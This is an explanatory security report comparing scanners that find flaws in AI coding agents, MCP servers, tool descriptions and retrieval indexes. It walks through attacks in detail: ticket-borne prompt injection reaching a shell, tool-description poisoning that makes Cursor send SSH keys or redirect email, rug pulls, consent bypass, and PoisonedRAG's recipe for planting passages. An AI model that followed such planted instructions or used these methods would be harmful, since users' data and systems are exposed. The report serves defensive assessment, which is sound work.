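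Agent Audit's taint analysis covers only one function at a time, so it can't connect a model query in one function of the assistant's code to a command run in another. It may well flag the second function anyway, because it treats all parameters as untrusted. But the warning wouldn't mention tickets, and it would start at the lower confidence if that function is not a tool. For JavaScript and TypeScript, Agent Audit only searches for text patterns.

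A separate check looks for user input that the code inserts into a system prompt. It reports where an injection could enter, regardless of how the code later uses the model's reply.

### What 22 samples can support

Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on a benchmark they built. The benchmark has 22 samples containing 42 vulnerabilities that experts had marked: 19 involving injection or code execution, 9 in MCP components and 14 involving data or authentication. Some samples reproduce published CVEs, and others copy patterns from production code.

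| | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 40 | 10 | 11 |
| Vulnerabilities missed | 2 | 32 | 26 |
| False positives | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall (share of vulnerabilities found) | 95.2% | 23.8% | 29.7% |
| Precision (share of reports that are correct) | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Time for 22,009 lines | 0.87 s | 5.94 s | 0.90 s |

The hits and misses in Bandit's column add up to 37 instead of 42, and over all 42 its recall would be 26.2%. Zhang and colleagues also report that Bandit found one vulnerability that neither rival did. That vulnerability would have to be one of Agent Audit's two misses, but they place both in a sample of TypeScript and Markdown, and Bandit analyses only Python.

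These slips don't change the order of the three, and neither would chance. By a standard calculation, 40 out of 42 is compatible with a true recall of anywhere from 84% to 99%, and Semgrep's 10 out of 42 with 13% to 39%. (The real ranges are somewhat wider, because vulnerabilities in the same sample resemble each other.)

The choice of samples is a bigger worry, because the scanner's developers also assembled the test and included many vulnerabilities that general scanners don't try to find. Ten of the 42 vulnerabilities concern MCP configuration, and Semgrep found none of these. Twelve are exposed credentials, and it found one. If these two groups don't overlap, Semgrep found nine of the remaining 20, most of which are flaws in code. Agent Audit's lead on flaws like A would then be about twofold rather than fourfold, which is still useful.

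Precision on the benchmark is harder to generalize to a real project. Zhang and colleagues picked samples because they contained vulnerabilities, whereas most of a company's code is harmless and offers far more occasions for a false alarm. All six false positives came from the rules for MCP configuration, so the taint rules have produced none so far, though they were tested on very little code. The benchmark is decent evidence that general scanners with their usual rules miss many vulnerabilities in agent software, but weak evidence that Agent Audit would find 95% of those in the company's coding assistant.

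The speed test covered 22,009 lines, exactly the size Zhang and colleagues give for Agent Audit's own source code, so they probably timed the scanner on itself. The scan took under a second, which is fast enough to check every code change. The scanner is fast partly because it never follows data from one function to the next.

### VIPER-MCP: finding a path, then attacking it

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines the MCP servers an agent connects to, rather than the agent itself. It assumes that the attacker can't call a server directly and can only write text that an agent will process. If the agent picks a vulnerable tool and passes it the attacker's value, the server's code performs the harmful action. VIPER-MCP looks for three kinds of flaw: command injection, server-side request forgery (the server contacts an address of the attacker's choice) and path traversal (the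 server opens a file outside the folder meant for it).

One flaw was in bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a desktop inside a container, an isolated environment on the host machine. One of its 16 tools writes files. The server inserted the requested file path, without checking it, into a shell command that ran with administrator rights, so anyone who could influence the path could run commands inside the container. The tool's description doesn't reveal this flaw.

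For the first phase, which is static, Sun and colleagues wrote about 1,200 lines of custom CodeQL queries. The queries treat the parameters of MCP tools as sources and trace them across functions to 367 possible sinks. CodeQL drops any path that goes through a sanitiser suited to its sink. A second pass identifies which tool each path belongs to, because the next phase has to get an agent to call that tool.

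In the second phase, a language model writes several requests meant to push a value along the path. A test agent, connected to a running copy of the server, receives each request and chooses which tool to call. Hooks inside the server record what arrives at the sink. Another model scores the attempt on whether the agent called the right tool and how far the value travelled, and VIPER-MCP revises the request and tries again. The hooks are a good design because the result doesn't depend on the agent's report of what it did.

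Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 public repositories and confirmed 106 previously unreported vulnerabilities, counting only those where they observed an effect beyond a value reaching the sink. They reported all of them to the affected developers and had received 67 CVE identifiers by the time of writing. On a random sample of 500 servers, VIPER-MCP took an average of about 15 minutes per server, including more than 13 minutes for the attack phase. A team could run it overnight but would be unlikely to run it for every code change.

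They also compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 that two experts had judged clean.

| Scanner | What it examines | Clean servers flagged | Vulnerable servers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | Code, then a running server | 0 of 130 | 10 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | A running server | 56 of 130 | 83 of 130 |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | Tool descriptions and server metadata | 32 of 130 | 95 of 130 |

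VIPER-MCP had an advantage in this test because 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers were its own discoveries. Sun and colleagues attribute its ten misses to kinds of flaw that it doesn't model, such as SQL injection, so all ten must be among the 63 servers that came from other people's CVEs. It missed 16% of those 63, about double the 7.7% that Sun and colleagues report for all 130. That still looks strong beside the other two, but Cisco's scanner had little chance in this test because a description rarely reveals a flaw in the code behind it. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on 130 clean servers, but its true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 2%.

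The method is of limited use for finding A because Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose purpose is to run commands, on the grounds that running a command is then expected behaviour. The assistant's shell tool is one of these, so VIPER-MCP would pass over it even if it were on an MCP server. The fault in A is in the agent, which lets a stranger's ticket determine what the shell tool runs.

The test agent also received each attack as its main request, whereas in A the hostile text arrives inside a ticket while the assistant is working for someone else. Sun and colleagues include both situations in their threat model, but a direct request is probably easier for an attacker.

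### How common these flaws are

Li and Gao give a broader count in their October 2025 survey, based on servers they collected that June and July. They ran Semgrep with its default rules for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, plus its rules for security audits and secrets. Their own program then extracted each server's tools and checked whether Semgrep's alerts fell inside one. This matters because a model can't reach a flaw in an installation script, for example. In one vulnerable server, which draws charts, the tool passed the model's argument straight to `eval`.

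Li and Gao found 833 vulnerable servers, spread unevenly across the four registries. They report a rate of 4.44% for mcp.so and 1.2% for MCP Store, and their counts give about 2.7% overall. These percentages are rough. Li and Gao describe the denominator as "extracted tools", and if it counts tools rather than servers, the share of vulnerable servers is higher. The 833 may also include duplicates, because some registry entries pointed to the same repository.

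To measure accuracy, Li and Gao inspected 41 of the flagged servers on mcp.so by hand and rejected four, a precision of about 90%. They accepted a finding when a tool's parameter flowed into the sink without validation. They did not attack the servers, so the paths they accepted are real but may not be exploitable.

VIPER-MCP found 106 vulnerabilities in 39,884 repositories, a rate of less than 0.3% and about a tenth of Li and Gao's. Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Sun and colleagues excluded code injection, which covers the `eval` case, and any flaw that had already been reported. They counted a flaw only if the server would start in an isolated environment, which can fail when a server depends on outside services, and if the attack succeeded. Their figure is therefore a minimum, and for this one group of flaws the true rate among public servers may well be closer to Li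 and Gao's.

### CWE-1427 and command injection

MITRE added a weakness type for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, to its catalogue in November 2024. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing a user's input from the developer's instructions. MITRE files it under CWE-77, which is also the parent of CWE-78.

Prompt injection has no fix equivalent to the one for command injection, where the developer passes the arguments to the program separately so that the shell never parses them. That fix works much like a parameterised query.

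MITRE nevertheless rates input sanitisation as highly effective against CWE-1427. This is right for its main example, in which a program asks a chatbot to compare two CWE entries and the fix is to reject any input that isn't "CWE-" followed by digits. No such pattern exists for A, because a support ticket has to contain free text. MITRE's other example, a system prompt that contains a secret token, is less convincing. MITRE adds a sentence telling the model to refuse requests for the token, and then considers the risk "significantly mitigated". It also suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether, which is the better fix.

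The consequences differ too. An attacker who exploits CWE-78 can run commands, whereas MITRE calls the consequences of CWE-1427 "entirely contextual". JFrog, a software security company, separates isolated prompt injection, where the model is connected to nothing that acts, from integrated prompt injection, where its output leads to commands or decisions. Published CWE-1427 vulnerabilities include both kinds. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a chat assistant that reveals its hidden system prompt. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists a flaw from August 2026 in the shell tool of Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where prompt injection could bypass the step that asks for the user's consent. Such approval steps protect a user only if the model's output can't switch them off.

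Few vulnerability records carry CWE-1427. GCVE's copy of the database listed 19, and CIRCL's later copy lists 29. Most of the vulnerabilities VIPER-MCP found would not be included in such a count, because Sun and colleagues classify them by what happens at the sink.

MITRE's examples suggest how to label A. For a library that generates database queries, MITRE records a chain in which prompt injection (CWE-1427) leads to code injection (CWE-94). The library appears to be Vanna.AI, where JFrog found the flaw. Following that example, A would be CWE-1427 leading to CWE-78. However, MITRE advises that another type may fit better when the root cause is trust in a third-party source, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. A ticket from a stranger is arguably such a source, so an analyst could reasonably drop CWE-1427. CWE-78 applies either way, so a scanner should list it first.

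### Rules in CodeQL and Semgrep

MITRE recommends detecting CWE-1427 by attacking the running system and reviewing its design, but doesn't mention static analysis. GitHub has nevertheless begun to ship static rules for it. In February, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026) announced an experimental query for Python. A regular query for JavaScript and TypeScript followed in July. According to GitHub's *System prompt injection*, this query belongs to the standard code-scanning suite, so projects in those languages get it by default. GitHub's September release notes (2026) list no further query of this kind.

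The July rule reports user-controlled text that flows into a system prompt or a tool description, but not text in an ordinary user message. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026-07-08)* (2026) shows that CodeQL treats these as two different kinds of sink. An old OpenAI interface that takes a single prompt with no separate roles moved from the first kind to the second.

In a JavaScript version of the assistant, the rule could catch A only if the developer had put the ticket into the system prompt. One repair GitHub recommends is moving such text into a user message. That would close the alert, but the model would still read the ticket and the shell would still run the reply, because the rule checks only where the ticket enters the prompt. A team could extend CodeQL to treat the model's reply as a source for its command injection query, much as Sun and colleagues extended CodeQL for the parameters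 of MCP tools.

The evidence on Semgrep is older. Zhang and colleagues, writing before GitHub's July rule, rated Semgrep's detection of risky prompt construction "partial" and noted that generic rule sets lacked patterns for prompt injection. Li and Gao found Semgrep's default rules good enough for ordinary flaws inside tools but plan to write custom rules for MCP servers to reduce false positives.

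### What a path proves

A path shows that the code wouldn't stop a hostile command, but the model might still refuse it, and some models refuse more often than others. Li and Gao planted an instruction in a tool's description to make a host misuse its built-in tools. In the code editor Windsurf, GPT-4o followed the instruction in one of five runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in all five. A static scan would give the same result whichever model was used. Both models date from before summer 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions less often.

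Models also interfere with attacks in less obvious ways. Sun and colleagues saw agents sanitize suspicious values before passing them on, for instance by escaping a quotation mark that the attack relied on. In one case VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to produce a visible effect, so a tester who stopped after three would have missed the vulnerability.

An attack's failure may also have more to do with the attacker than with the target. With GPT-5.4, VIPER-MCP exploited 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Sun and colleagues repeated the test on the same server code with five smaller or cheaper models in different roles, and the best combination exploited 88. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing and scoring the attacks, the total never exceeded two, because that model refused to help. Changing the model under attack made much less difference. With GPT-5.4-mini as the attacker, the total stayed between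 83 and 88.

Even if each attempt is unlikely to work, an attacker who can easily make many attempts can have a high chance of succeeding at least once. If the assistant obeys a hostile ticket with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tickets works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5% per ticket, 30 tickets give the attacker a 79% chance. Attempts with identical wording wouldn't be fully independent, but an attacker can vary the wording.

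A confirmed exploit proves that at least one text works on at least one model, which helps persuade a doubtful maintainer and can move a finding up the queue. The absence of an exploit proves much less. MITRE advises repeating each test several times, and again whenever the model changes. The supplier of a hosted model may change it without the company's involvement. So the company should close A only when a code change blocks the path, not because an attack failed.

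Even then, Agent Audit may keep reporting the vulnerability, because the sanitisers that Zhang and colleagues name for it don't include a list of permitted commands. The developer might have to suppress the finding by hand, although the useless type check would have removed it automatically.

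## Scanning tool descriptions for poisoning and untrusted content

Taint analysis is little use for finding B, because the server's code may be harmless and the attack is a sentence in a tool's description. Scanners for this problem check descriptions instead of code, and most look for planted text. The research tool MCPSEC instead uses legitimate descriptions to identify which tools are likely to pass untrusted text to the model.

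### The disclosure of April 2025

The name "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer published on 1 April 2025. Their company, Invariant Labs, builds security products for agents. They wrote an MCP server with a single tool, whose code only added two numbers. In the tool's description, they told the model to read a configuration file and a private SSH key (a file that gives access to other computers), pass their contents along in an extra parameter and not mention it. When they used the tool in Cursor, the agent read the files and sent them to the server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid the key, so the approval step gave no protection.

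Since the model reads the descriptions from every connected server, the agent need not call the poisoned tool at all. In a second experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and to a malicious one that adds numbers. The malicious tool's description stated that all email had to go to a certain address. The agent then sent the user's email to that address, although the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing: the text of one tool alters how the model uses another. The log showed only a call to the trusted email tool, and the sole trace of the attack was the wrong address among its arguments. (Li and Gao use the term more narrowly, for cases where the altered value also exploits a flaw in the other tool's code.)

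A "rug pull" is a change to a tool's description after the user has approved the tool and has little reason to read the description again. According to Li and Gao, hosts fetch fresh descriptions when they restart, so a developer can load the new text just by closing and reopening the editor. If the new text shadows a trusted tool, the malicious server may never appear in the log.

The notification's evidence is weak. The attack was demonstrated in only one host, with no count of how often it failed, by a company that sells protection against it. Li and Gao provide better evidence, since they got both poisoning and their version of shadowing to work on all four hosts they tested.

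### From MCP-Scan to Snyk Agent Scan

Ten days after the disclosure, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a free scanner for these attacks. The security company Snyk now owns the program and calls it Snyk Agent Scan. Homebrew's *snyk-agent-scan*, a software catalogue page, confirms its former name, mcp-scan. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, records version 0.6.0 in August 2026.

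Agent Scan searches a computer for the configuration files of 13 known agents, including Cursor and Claude Code. It connects to each MCP server listed there and requests the descriptions of its tools. It also reads agent skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The company's in-house assistant isn't one of the 13, so a developer would have to give the scanner the path to the assistant's configuration file.

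Many MCP servers run on the user's own machine, and Agent Scan has to start them to get their descriptions. Snyk warns that a scan therefore executes whatever commands the configuration file contains, and recommends an isolated environment for unvetted servers. The scanner asks for permission before it starts each server. Nobody can respond in an automated pipeline, so the team has to turn off the prompt with `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers`. The server in finding B runs on a third party's machines, so the scanner only has to connect to it.

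The scanner checks descriptions in several ways:

- It looks for words that often appear in attacks, such as "ignore" and "important".
- It looks for references to tools on other servers, which may indicate shadowing.
- It sends names and descriptions to an online service, where a model judges whether they contain malicious instructions.
- It compares each description with a stored hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes.

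The online check sends the names and descriptions of the company's internal tools to Snyk, though Snyk states that the scanner doesn't store or log the contents of tool calls. If the service is down, the scanner reports an analysis error. A pipeline should treat this error as an unfinished scan, since the word list alone would miss most carefully written attacks.

It is unclear whether the scanner still uses hashes to detect rug pulls. On the download page for an early release under the new name, Snyk said the scanner detected them "via hashing". Snyk's current summary mentions tool poisoning and several other threats but not rug pulls, though it gives only examples, so the check may still be there. A company that relies on it can find out by changing a description on a test server and scanning again.

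Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists the categories that the scanner reports. Codes that begin with E are issues to fix as soon as possible, W marks a warning, and TF marks a "toxic flow", a dangerous combination of tools that are harmless individually. These are the main ones for tools, with one for skills:

| Code | What the scanner found |
|---|---|
| E001 | A prompt injection in a tool's description |
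| E002 | A description that refers to a tool on another server |
| E003 | A description that interferes with the agent's course of action |
| W001 | A suspicious word in a description |
| W003 | A description that has changed |
| W011 | A skill that reads content from untrusted public sources |
| TF001 | Tools that together let an attacker leak private data |
| TF002 | Tools that together let an attacker do irreversible damage |

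TF001 requires one tool that brings in untrusted content, one that exposes private data and one that can send data out. A single tool may fill all three roles. The coding assistant meets these conditions because tickets are untrusted, the repositories are private and the shell can contact any address. Agent Scan might still not report it if the shell tool is built into the assistant and not offered by an MCP server, because the scanner then has no description of the tool to examine.

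The toxic flow codes are a good solution for scanners that examine one tool at a time. They will also fire often, because an agent that reads the web, opens files and sends messages in normal use meets the definition. A TF001 result describes what an attacker could do with the tools, so the company would need other evidence to tell whether anyone has tried.

### What the scanner would make of finding B

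Suppose B's tool converts dates, and its description tells the model to fetch the repository token before each conversion. The scanner should report E001, and it could add E003 because the text directs the agent's behaviour. It could also report E002 if the text names a tool on another server, W001 if it contains a listed word, and W003 if the server's owner added the instruction after an earlier scan. One sentence could therefore produce five results, so it would help the team to group them by tool.

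The recommended response to E001 is to deactivate the tool immediately, which is the right advice for B. The company can't edit a third party's description, and reporting the problem and waiting for a fix would be unwise because the server's owner may have written the instruction. The company can easily find another way to convert dates.

The hash helps only if the company first approved a clean version. If the instruction was already there, the scanner stores the hash of the poisoned text and reports no change until the text changes. A changed hash gives the developer little information about the edit, since a corrected spelling mistake and a new attack produce the same warning. The hash also covers only the description, so the server's owner can change what the tool does with a date, or any other input, without changing the hash.

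Developers can whitelist a tool, after which the scanner shows it in green "even if issues are detected". Somebody who whitelists a tool to get rid of a W001 would also hide any E001 on the same tool.

### How many alarms are real

Word lists produce false alarms because honest developers also write emphatically. Li and Gao built such a check by combining synonyms for each word of a typical prompt-injection phrase and searching for the resulting phrases, along with labels that attract a model's attention. Most of the 18 servers it flagged were demonstrations, such as a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Five others directed the model to call another tool, apparently without bad intent. One was an email tool that used an "important" label to tell the model which tool to use for removing a message from the inbox.

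The email tool would probably trigger W001 and arguably E003, whose definition includes the rule that tools should not give the agent instructions. The rule is sensible for a security team, but breaking it is weak evidence of an attack, because developers often have good reason to explain when to use a tool or what to do with its result.

If real poisoning is as rare as Li and Gao's results suggest, even an accurate scanner will mostly raise false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 servers, 10 of them poisoned, a scanner that catches 90% of the poisoned servers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 9 poisoned servers and about 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. However, Li and Gao's check could find only attacks that resemble familiar phrases, so it may have missed poisoned descriptions worded differently. A larger share of alarms would also be real for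 a company that scans a few servers after an incident, because an attack is more likely in that case.

In Sun and colleagues' test of VIPER-MCP, Cisco's MCP scanner, which also examines descriptions, flagged 27% of the vulnerable servers and 25% of the clean ones, so its alarms were almost no help in telling whether a server's code had a flaw. The test didn't cover poisoned descriptions, so it doesn't show how well the scanner detects them. If the experts who judged servers clean looked only for flaws in code, some of the alarms on those servers may have concerned real problems in their descriptions.

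### MCPSEC: which tools bring in a stranger's text

A server that isn't malicious can still deliver an attack. For example, a tool that fetches web pages passes on any instructions the pages contain. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents MCPSEC, a scanner that looks for such tools using only their names, descriptions and input schemas. (This is a different group from Agent Audit's developers.) "No-box" means that the analyst can neither read the code nor interact with the running system. Of 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry, 3,007 (16%) gave only a remote address, with no package or link to source code, so a code scanner can't examine them.

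MCPSEC assumes that the server is honest and its tool descriptions are true. The attacker is an outsider who can write a web page, comment or package that a tool later reads. Finding B is outside its scope because the description itself is the attack. MCPSEC would be more useful for identifying the ticket-reading tool as the entry point of finding A.

The method depends on what a description implies about the code. For example, if a conference website's documentation mentions a search box for submitted papers, every working version of that site must pass the user's text to some kind of database query, though the analyst can't tell whether the query is safe. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this unavoidable connection an irreducible data flow. For an MCP tool, it runs from an outside source through the tool to the text that the model reads.

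In the first of MCPSEC's two stages, a language model reads all of a server's descriptions and lists the systems that are clearly involved, such as an outside service or a database. It then considers each tool separately and adds any that might plausibly be there, such as a cache, even on weak evidence. Next, it predicts for each tool which way data moves, whether an outsider could have written the data and how much of the text survives. A program that doesn't use a model then assembles these predictions into paths and discards any that don't lead from an outsider's text to the tool's output. The developers keep doubtful paths because they would rather check a wrong guess later than miss a vulnerable tool.

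In the second stage, the model rates each path on four axes. A high rating always means more risk, so a "high" rating for sanitisation means the path has no sanitisation.

| Axis | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload fidelity | Text arrives intact | No such level | Text is summarised or reduced |
| Attacker controllability | Anyone can supply the text | Attacker needs an account or role | Attacker needs local access |
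| Semantic expressiveness | Output is free text | No such level | Output is an ID, a hash or one of a few fixed values |
| Sanitisation | No defence | Length limits or truncation | Escaping, filtering or redaction |

A tool that returns the full text of a ticket would probably rate high on fidelity, expressiveness and sanitisation, and medium on controllability if people need an account to write a ticket. A tool that returns only "open" or "closed" would rate low on expressiveness, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into either word.

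For each path it considers vulnerable, the model also writes a short attack scenario, which the developers call a theory of concept. One involves a Slack tool that updates a group's settings. An attacker could put an instruction in the group's description, and the tool might return it to the model using the tool when somebody later renamed the group. Testing this would require a paid workspace and the right role, but the server's developers can still use the scenario to see where to look.

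### What MCPSEC's results support

Zhang, Hu and colleagues drew 20 servers at random from 86 popular ones and sampled up to ten tools from each, 177 in total. All 20 servers have public code, which the researchers used to check the results but withheld from MCPSEC. The average cost was $1.65 per server with GPT-5.4.

The evaluation compared MCPSEC with two simpler uses of the same model. One baseline asked for an answer in a single step, using the same threat model and four axes but without reconstructing data flows. The other, the "agentic" baseline, then let the model revise its answer until it rated the answer satisfactory. The model made no revisions for about two-thirds of the tools.

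To establish which tools were vulnerable, the researchers built controlled attacks for those they could test safely and ethically, and confirmed 95.

| | MCPSEC | Agentic baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tools flagged, of 177 | 143 | 98 |
| Confirmed vulnerable tools flagged, of 95 | 94 | 81 |
| Recall | 98.9% | 85.3% |
| Share of flagged tools that were confirmed | 66% | 83% |

MCPSEC's recall is less impressive than it looks, because it flagged 143 tools, or 81% of the total. Flagging that many at random would catch 77 of the 95 vulnerable tools on average. The baseline was more selective and caught 81, compared with only 53 expected by chance. MCPSEC found 13 more vulnerable tools than the baseline but raised 45 more flags. The extra flags are worthwhile in an audit where people will follow up every one, but less so in a warning that developers see each time they install a server.

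The last row of the table is a minimum for both methods. The researchers couldn't safely test every tool, so some of the 82 tools without a confirmed vulnerability may be vulnerable, and the researchers couldn't calculate a proper false-alarm rate. The evaluators' review of the source code gives a rough estimate. From the tool descriptions alone, they judged 85% of MCPSEC's 143 attack scenarios plausible. After seeing the code, they judged 73% plausible, 2% partly plausible and 24% (35 scenarios) implausible.

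Most of the implausible scenarios failed because the tool reduced the outside text to something like a count or a status code, and its description didn't mention that it did so. Agreement between MCPSEC and the evaluators on expressiveness fell from 87% to 63% for the same reason. A description typically explains what a tool is for but not the exact form of its output. Developers could make such scans more accurate by declaring the output format, and reduce the risk by returning only the fields a task needs.

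The researchers also ran the flagged tools with harmless data. In 104 of 143 cases, outside text reached the output in a form that could carry an instruction, though only 16 tools passed it on verbatim. Of the 143 tools, 132 had no sanitisation. This is probably the study's most useful result, because it doesn't depend on how accurate MCPSEC's predictions are. Even popular servers, many of them maintained by the company whose service they connect to, pass outside text to the model without sanitising it.

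The study counts a tool as vulnerable if an attacker's text can reach the model in a form that could work as an instruction, whether or not any model obeys it. The researchers chose this definition because an attack's success varies with the model and the wording. The definition is reasonable for comparing tools, but the study did not demonstrate a break-in for each of the 95 tools it counted. In one case, the researchers did carry out a full attack. They asked an agent to summarise a web page, and text on the page led it to run a script that sent stored login data, which they had planted, to another server.

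Another reason for some caution is that the evaluators were members of the research team. At least two people judged each tool, and their answers matched 83% of the time before discussion.

### Disagreement between scanners

The two methods disagreed on many tools even though they used the same model and the same descriptions. Both flagged 97 tools and both passed 33. MCPSEC alone flagged 46, and the agentic baseline alone flagged one. Cohen's kappa from these counts is 0.43, well below the 0.76 that Shifat and colleagues' two human labellers reached on their security advisories. (The tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

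The baseline and MCPSEC differed mostly on what counts as a trusted source. Of the 14 vulnerable tools that the baseline missed, 12 belonged to collaboration services such as GitHub and Slack. The baseline classified merging a code change or looking up a user's profile as safe because the platform is trustworthy. MCPSEC analyzed each field in the response and identified the titles and biographies as text written by other users. A company comparing two scanners should therefore check whose text each one treats as safe before comparing how many alarms they raise.

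Agent skills raise the same question. Snyk's *implementing-github-advanced-security-for-code-scanning* (2026), an audit of a skill with that name, gives it a W011 warning because its scripts read GitHub data that other people may have written. Snyk's *codex-docs* (2026) gives the same warning to a documentation skill that enables web search. Both warnings are accurate, but the first skill could hardly avoid reading GitHub data, since its purpose is to process GitHub security alerts. Each audit also has two labels that seem to conflict. For example, the GitHub skill is labeled "high risk: 0.70" in one line and "MEDIUM" in another. A developer could easily read the 0.70 as the probability of an attack.

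Snyk's product page *Evo Agent Scan* reports that 13.4% of skills have at least one critical problem, and gives prompt injection as an example. The same page advertises "prompt injection in 36%". If both figures describe the same skills, most of the prompt injection must be rated below critical, perhaps because the 36% includes exposure of the W011 kind. Neither percentage measures how many skills are malicious.

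Scanners also miss some harmful skills. Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmless Yet Harmful* that skills with innocent wording could make coding agents more likely to install packages that don't exist, and that existing static, model-based and agent-based defences failed to catch these skills. An attacker can register one of those package names and wait for an agent to install it. A better list of suspicious words wouldn't solve the problem, because the harm comes from how the model responds to ordinary advice.

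### Attacks that leave no trace in a description

Rostamzadeh and colleagues classify attacks on MCP systems by where a defence could stop them. They divide the system into six layers and assign each attack a primary layer, where a defence is first feasible, and a secondary layer in case that defence fails. They mapped existing defences onto these layers and found that most were concentrated on tools, with gaps in the host, the transport between client and server, and the supply chain.

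Description scanners belong to the well-covered part. The table applies the six layers to them and gives an example of an attack that the scanner would miss at each layer.

| Layer | Example | Why the description doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Somebody has trained a hidden trigger into the model | The tools are all honest |
| Host | The host gives the agent more access than the user intended | The fault is in the host's settings |
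| Client | The client trusts a server's response and acts on it | The response arrives after the scan |
| Server | A tool hides stolen data in a normal-looking reply | The description can be accurate as far as it goes |
| Transport | Somebody alters messages on the network | The server sent the right text |
| Registry | An attacker substitutes another version of a tool | The attacker can copy the old description |

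Li and Gao found examples in the host and registry layers. When two servers in Cursor offered a tool with the same name, the model chose one and Cursor ran the other. When they reported this, Cursor classified it as a functional issue. Some server links in the registries still depended on old GitHub account names, and an attacker could re-register 304 of these names to take over the servers. They also found 408 groups of packages on npm, a public software registry, whose names differed only in an added "mcp" or "server". In 81% of these groups, different developers maintained the packages. Most are presumably innocent, but a user who picks the wrong package could install a stranger's code under a familiar description.

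A scanner can check for some of these problems if it examines more than the description. Li and Gao's tool tests whether the account behind a server's link still exists, and any scanner with access to all of a user's servers could warn about duplicate names. Attacks at the server and transport layers are harder to scan for because they happen while the agent is working. Stopping them requires monitoring or restricting tool calls, for example by having the host check an email's recipient against the user's request.

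Rostamzadeh and colleagues assigned the layers by reasoning about who controls what, and did not consider how often each attack occurs or succeeds. Their map can therefore show the company which layers lack a defence, but not which gap to close first. For finding B, the description scan is still the right place to start, because the malicious text is in the description and a single scan can find it before the assistant uses the server.

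## Finding retrieval poisoning: PoisonedRAG and tests of document indexes

In finding C, any employee can write to the assistant's documentation index. Perhaps nobody has misused that access yet, so unlike in finding B, there may be no malicious text for a scanner to detect. The severity depends on how easily one planted page could change the assistant's answers.

### How a passage reaches the model

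The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means that a program looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. This takes four steps:

1. The program splits each document into short passages, or chunks.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into its embedding, a vector of numbers.
3. When a question arrives, the program turns it into a vector too and finds the chunks with the most similar vectors. This is nearest-neighbour search.
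4. The program inserts the best few chunks into the prompt, and the model answers.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The question's vector is (0.6, 0.8), and two chunks have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). A common measure of similarity, the dot product, multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results. The first chunk scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so the program ranks the first higher. Many systems then apply a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate chunk together and reorders the candidates. None of these steps checks who wrote a chunk or whether it is true.

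### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack that most later studies use as their reference point. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and adds a few texts to the document store. In the harder version, the attacker can't read the store, query the answering model or access the retriever.

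A planted text has to rank among the top results for the question (the retrieval condition) and make the model give the false answer after reading it (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues wrote a separate part of the text for each condition. For generation, they asked GPT-4 for a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer, checked that it misled a model, and tried again if it didn't. This took at most two or three attempts on average. For retrieval, they then put the question in front of the passage, because no text is more similar to the question than the question itself.

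PoisonedRAG tested its attack on three public sets of questions, each with its own store: Natural Questions (2,681,468 texts), HotpotQA (5,233,329) and MS-MARCO (8,841,823). It chose 100 factual questions from each set and planted five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across eight models, the rate was at least 88%.

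Simpler attacks on Natural Questions show why both conditions matter:

| What the attacker plants | Planted texts retrieved | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The system retrieved only five passages per question, so the attacker's five texts could fill every place even though the store held millions. At a 96% retrieval rate, almost all the passages the model received were the attacker's. The difficulty of the attack therefore depends little on the size of the store and much more on how many good passages compete for the same question.

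### What happens under more realistic conditions

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also notes that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the retrieved passages. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by adding more texts with the correct answer to each store. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA, but a variant of CorruptRAG, a newer attack, still succeeded on half of the Natural Questions targets. The starting figure of 62% is well below the original 97%. Lenient scoring probably doesn't explain the gap, since Zou and colleagues' own check by hand gave 86% to 98%, but a different answering model might.

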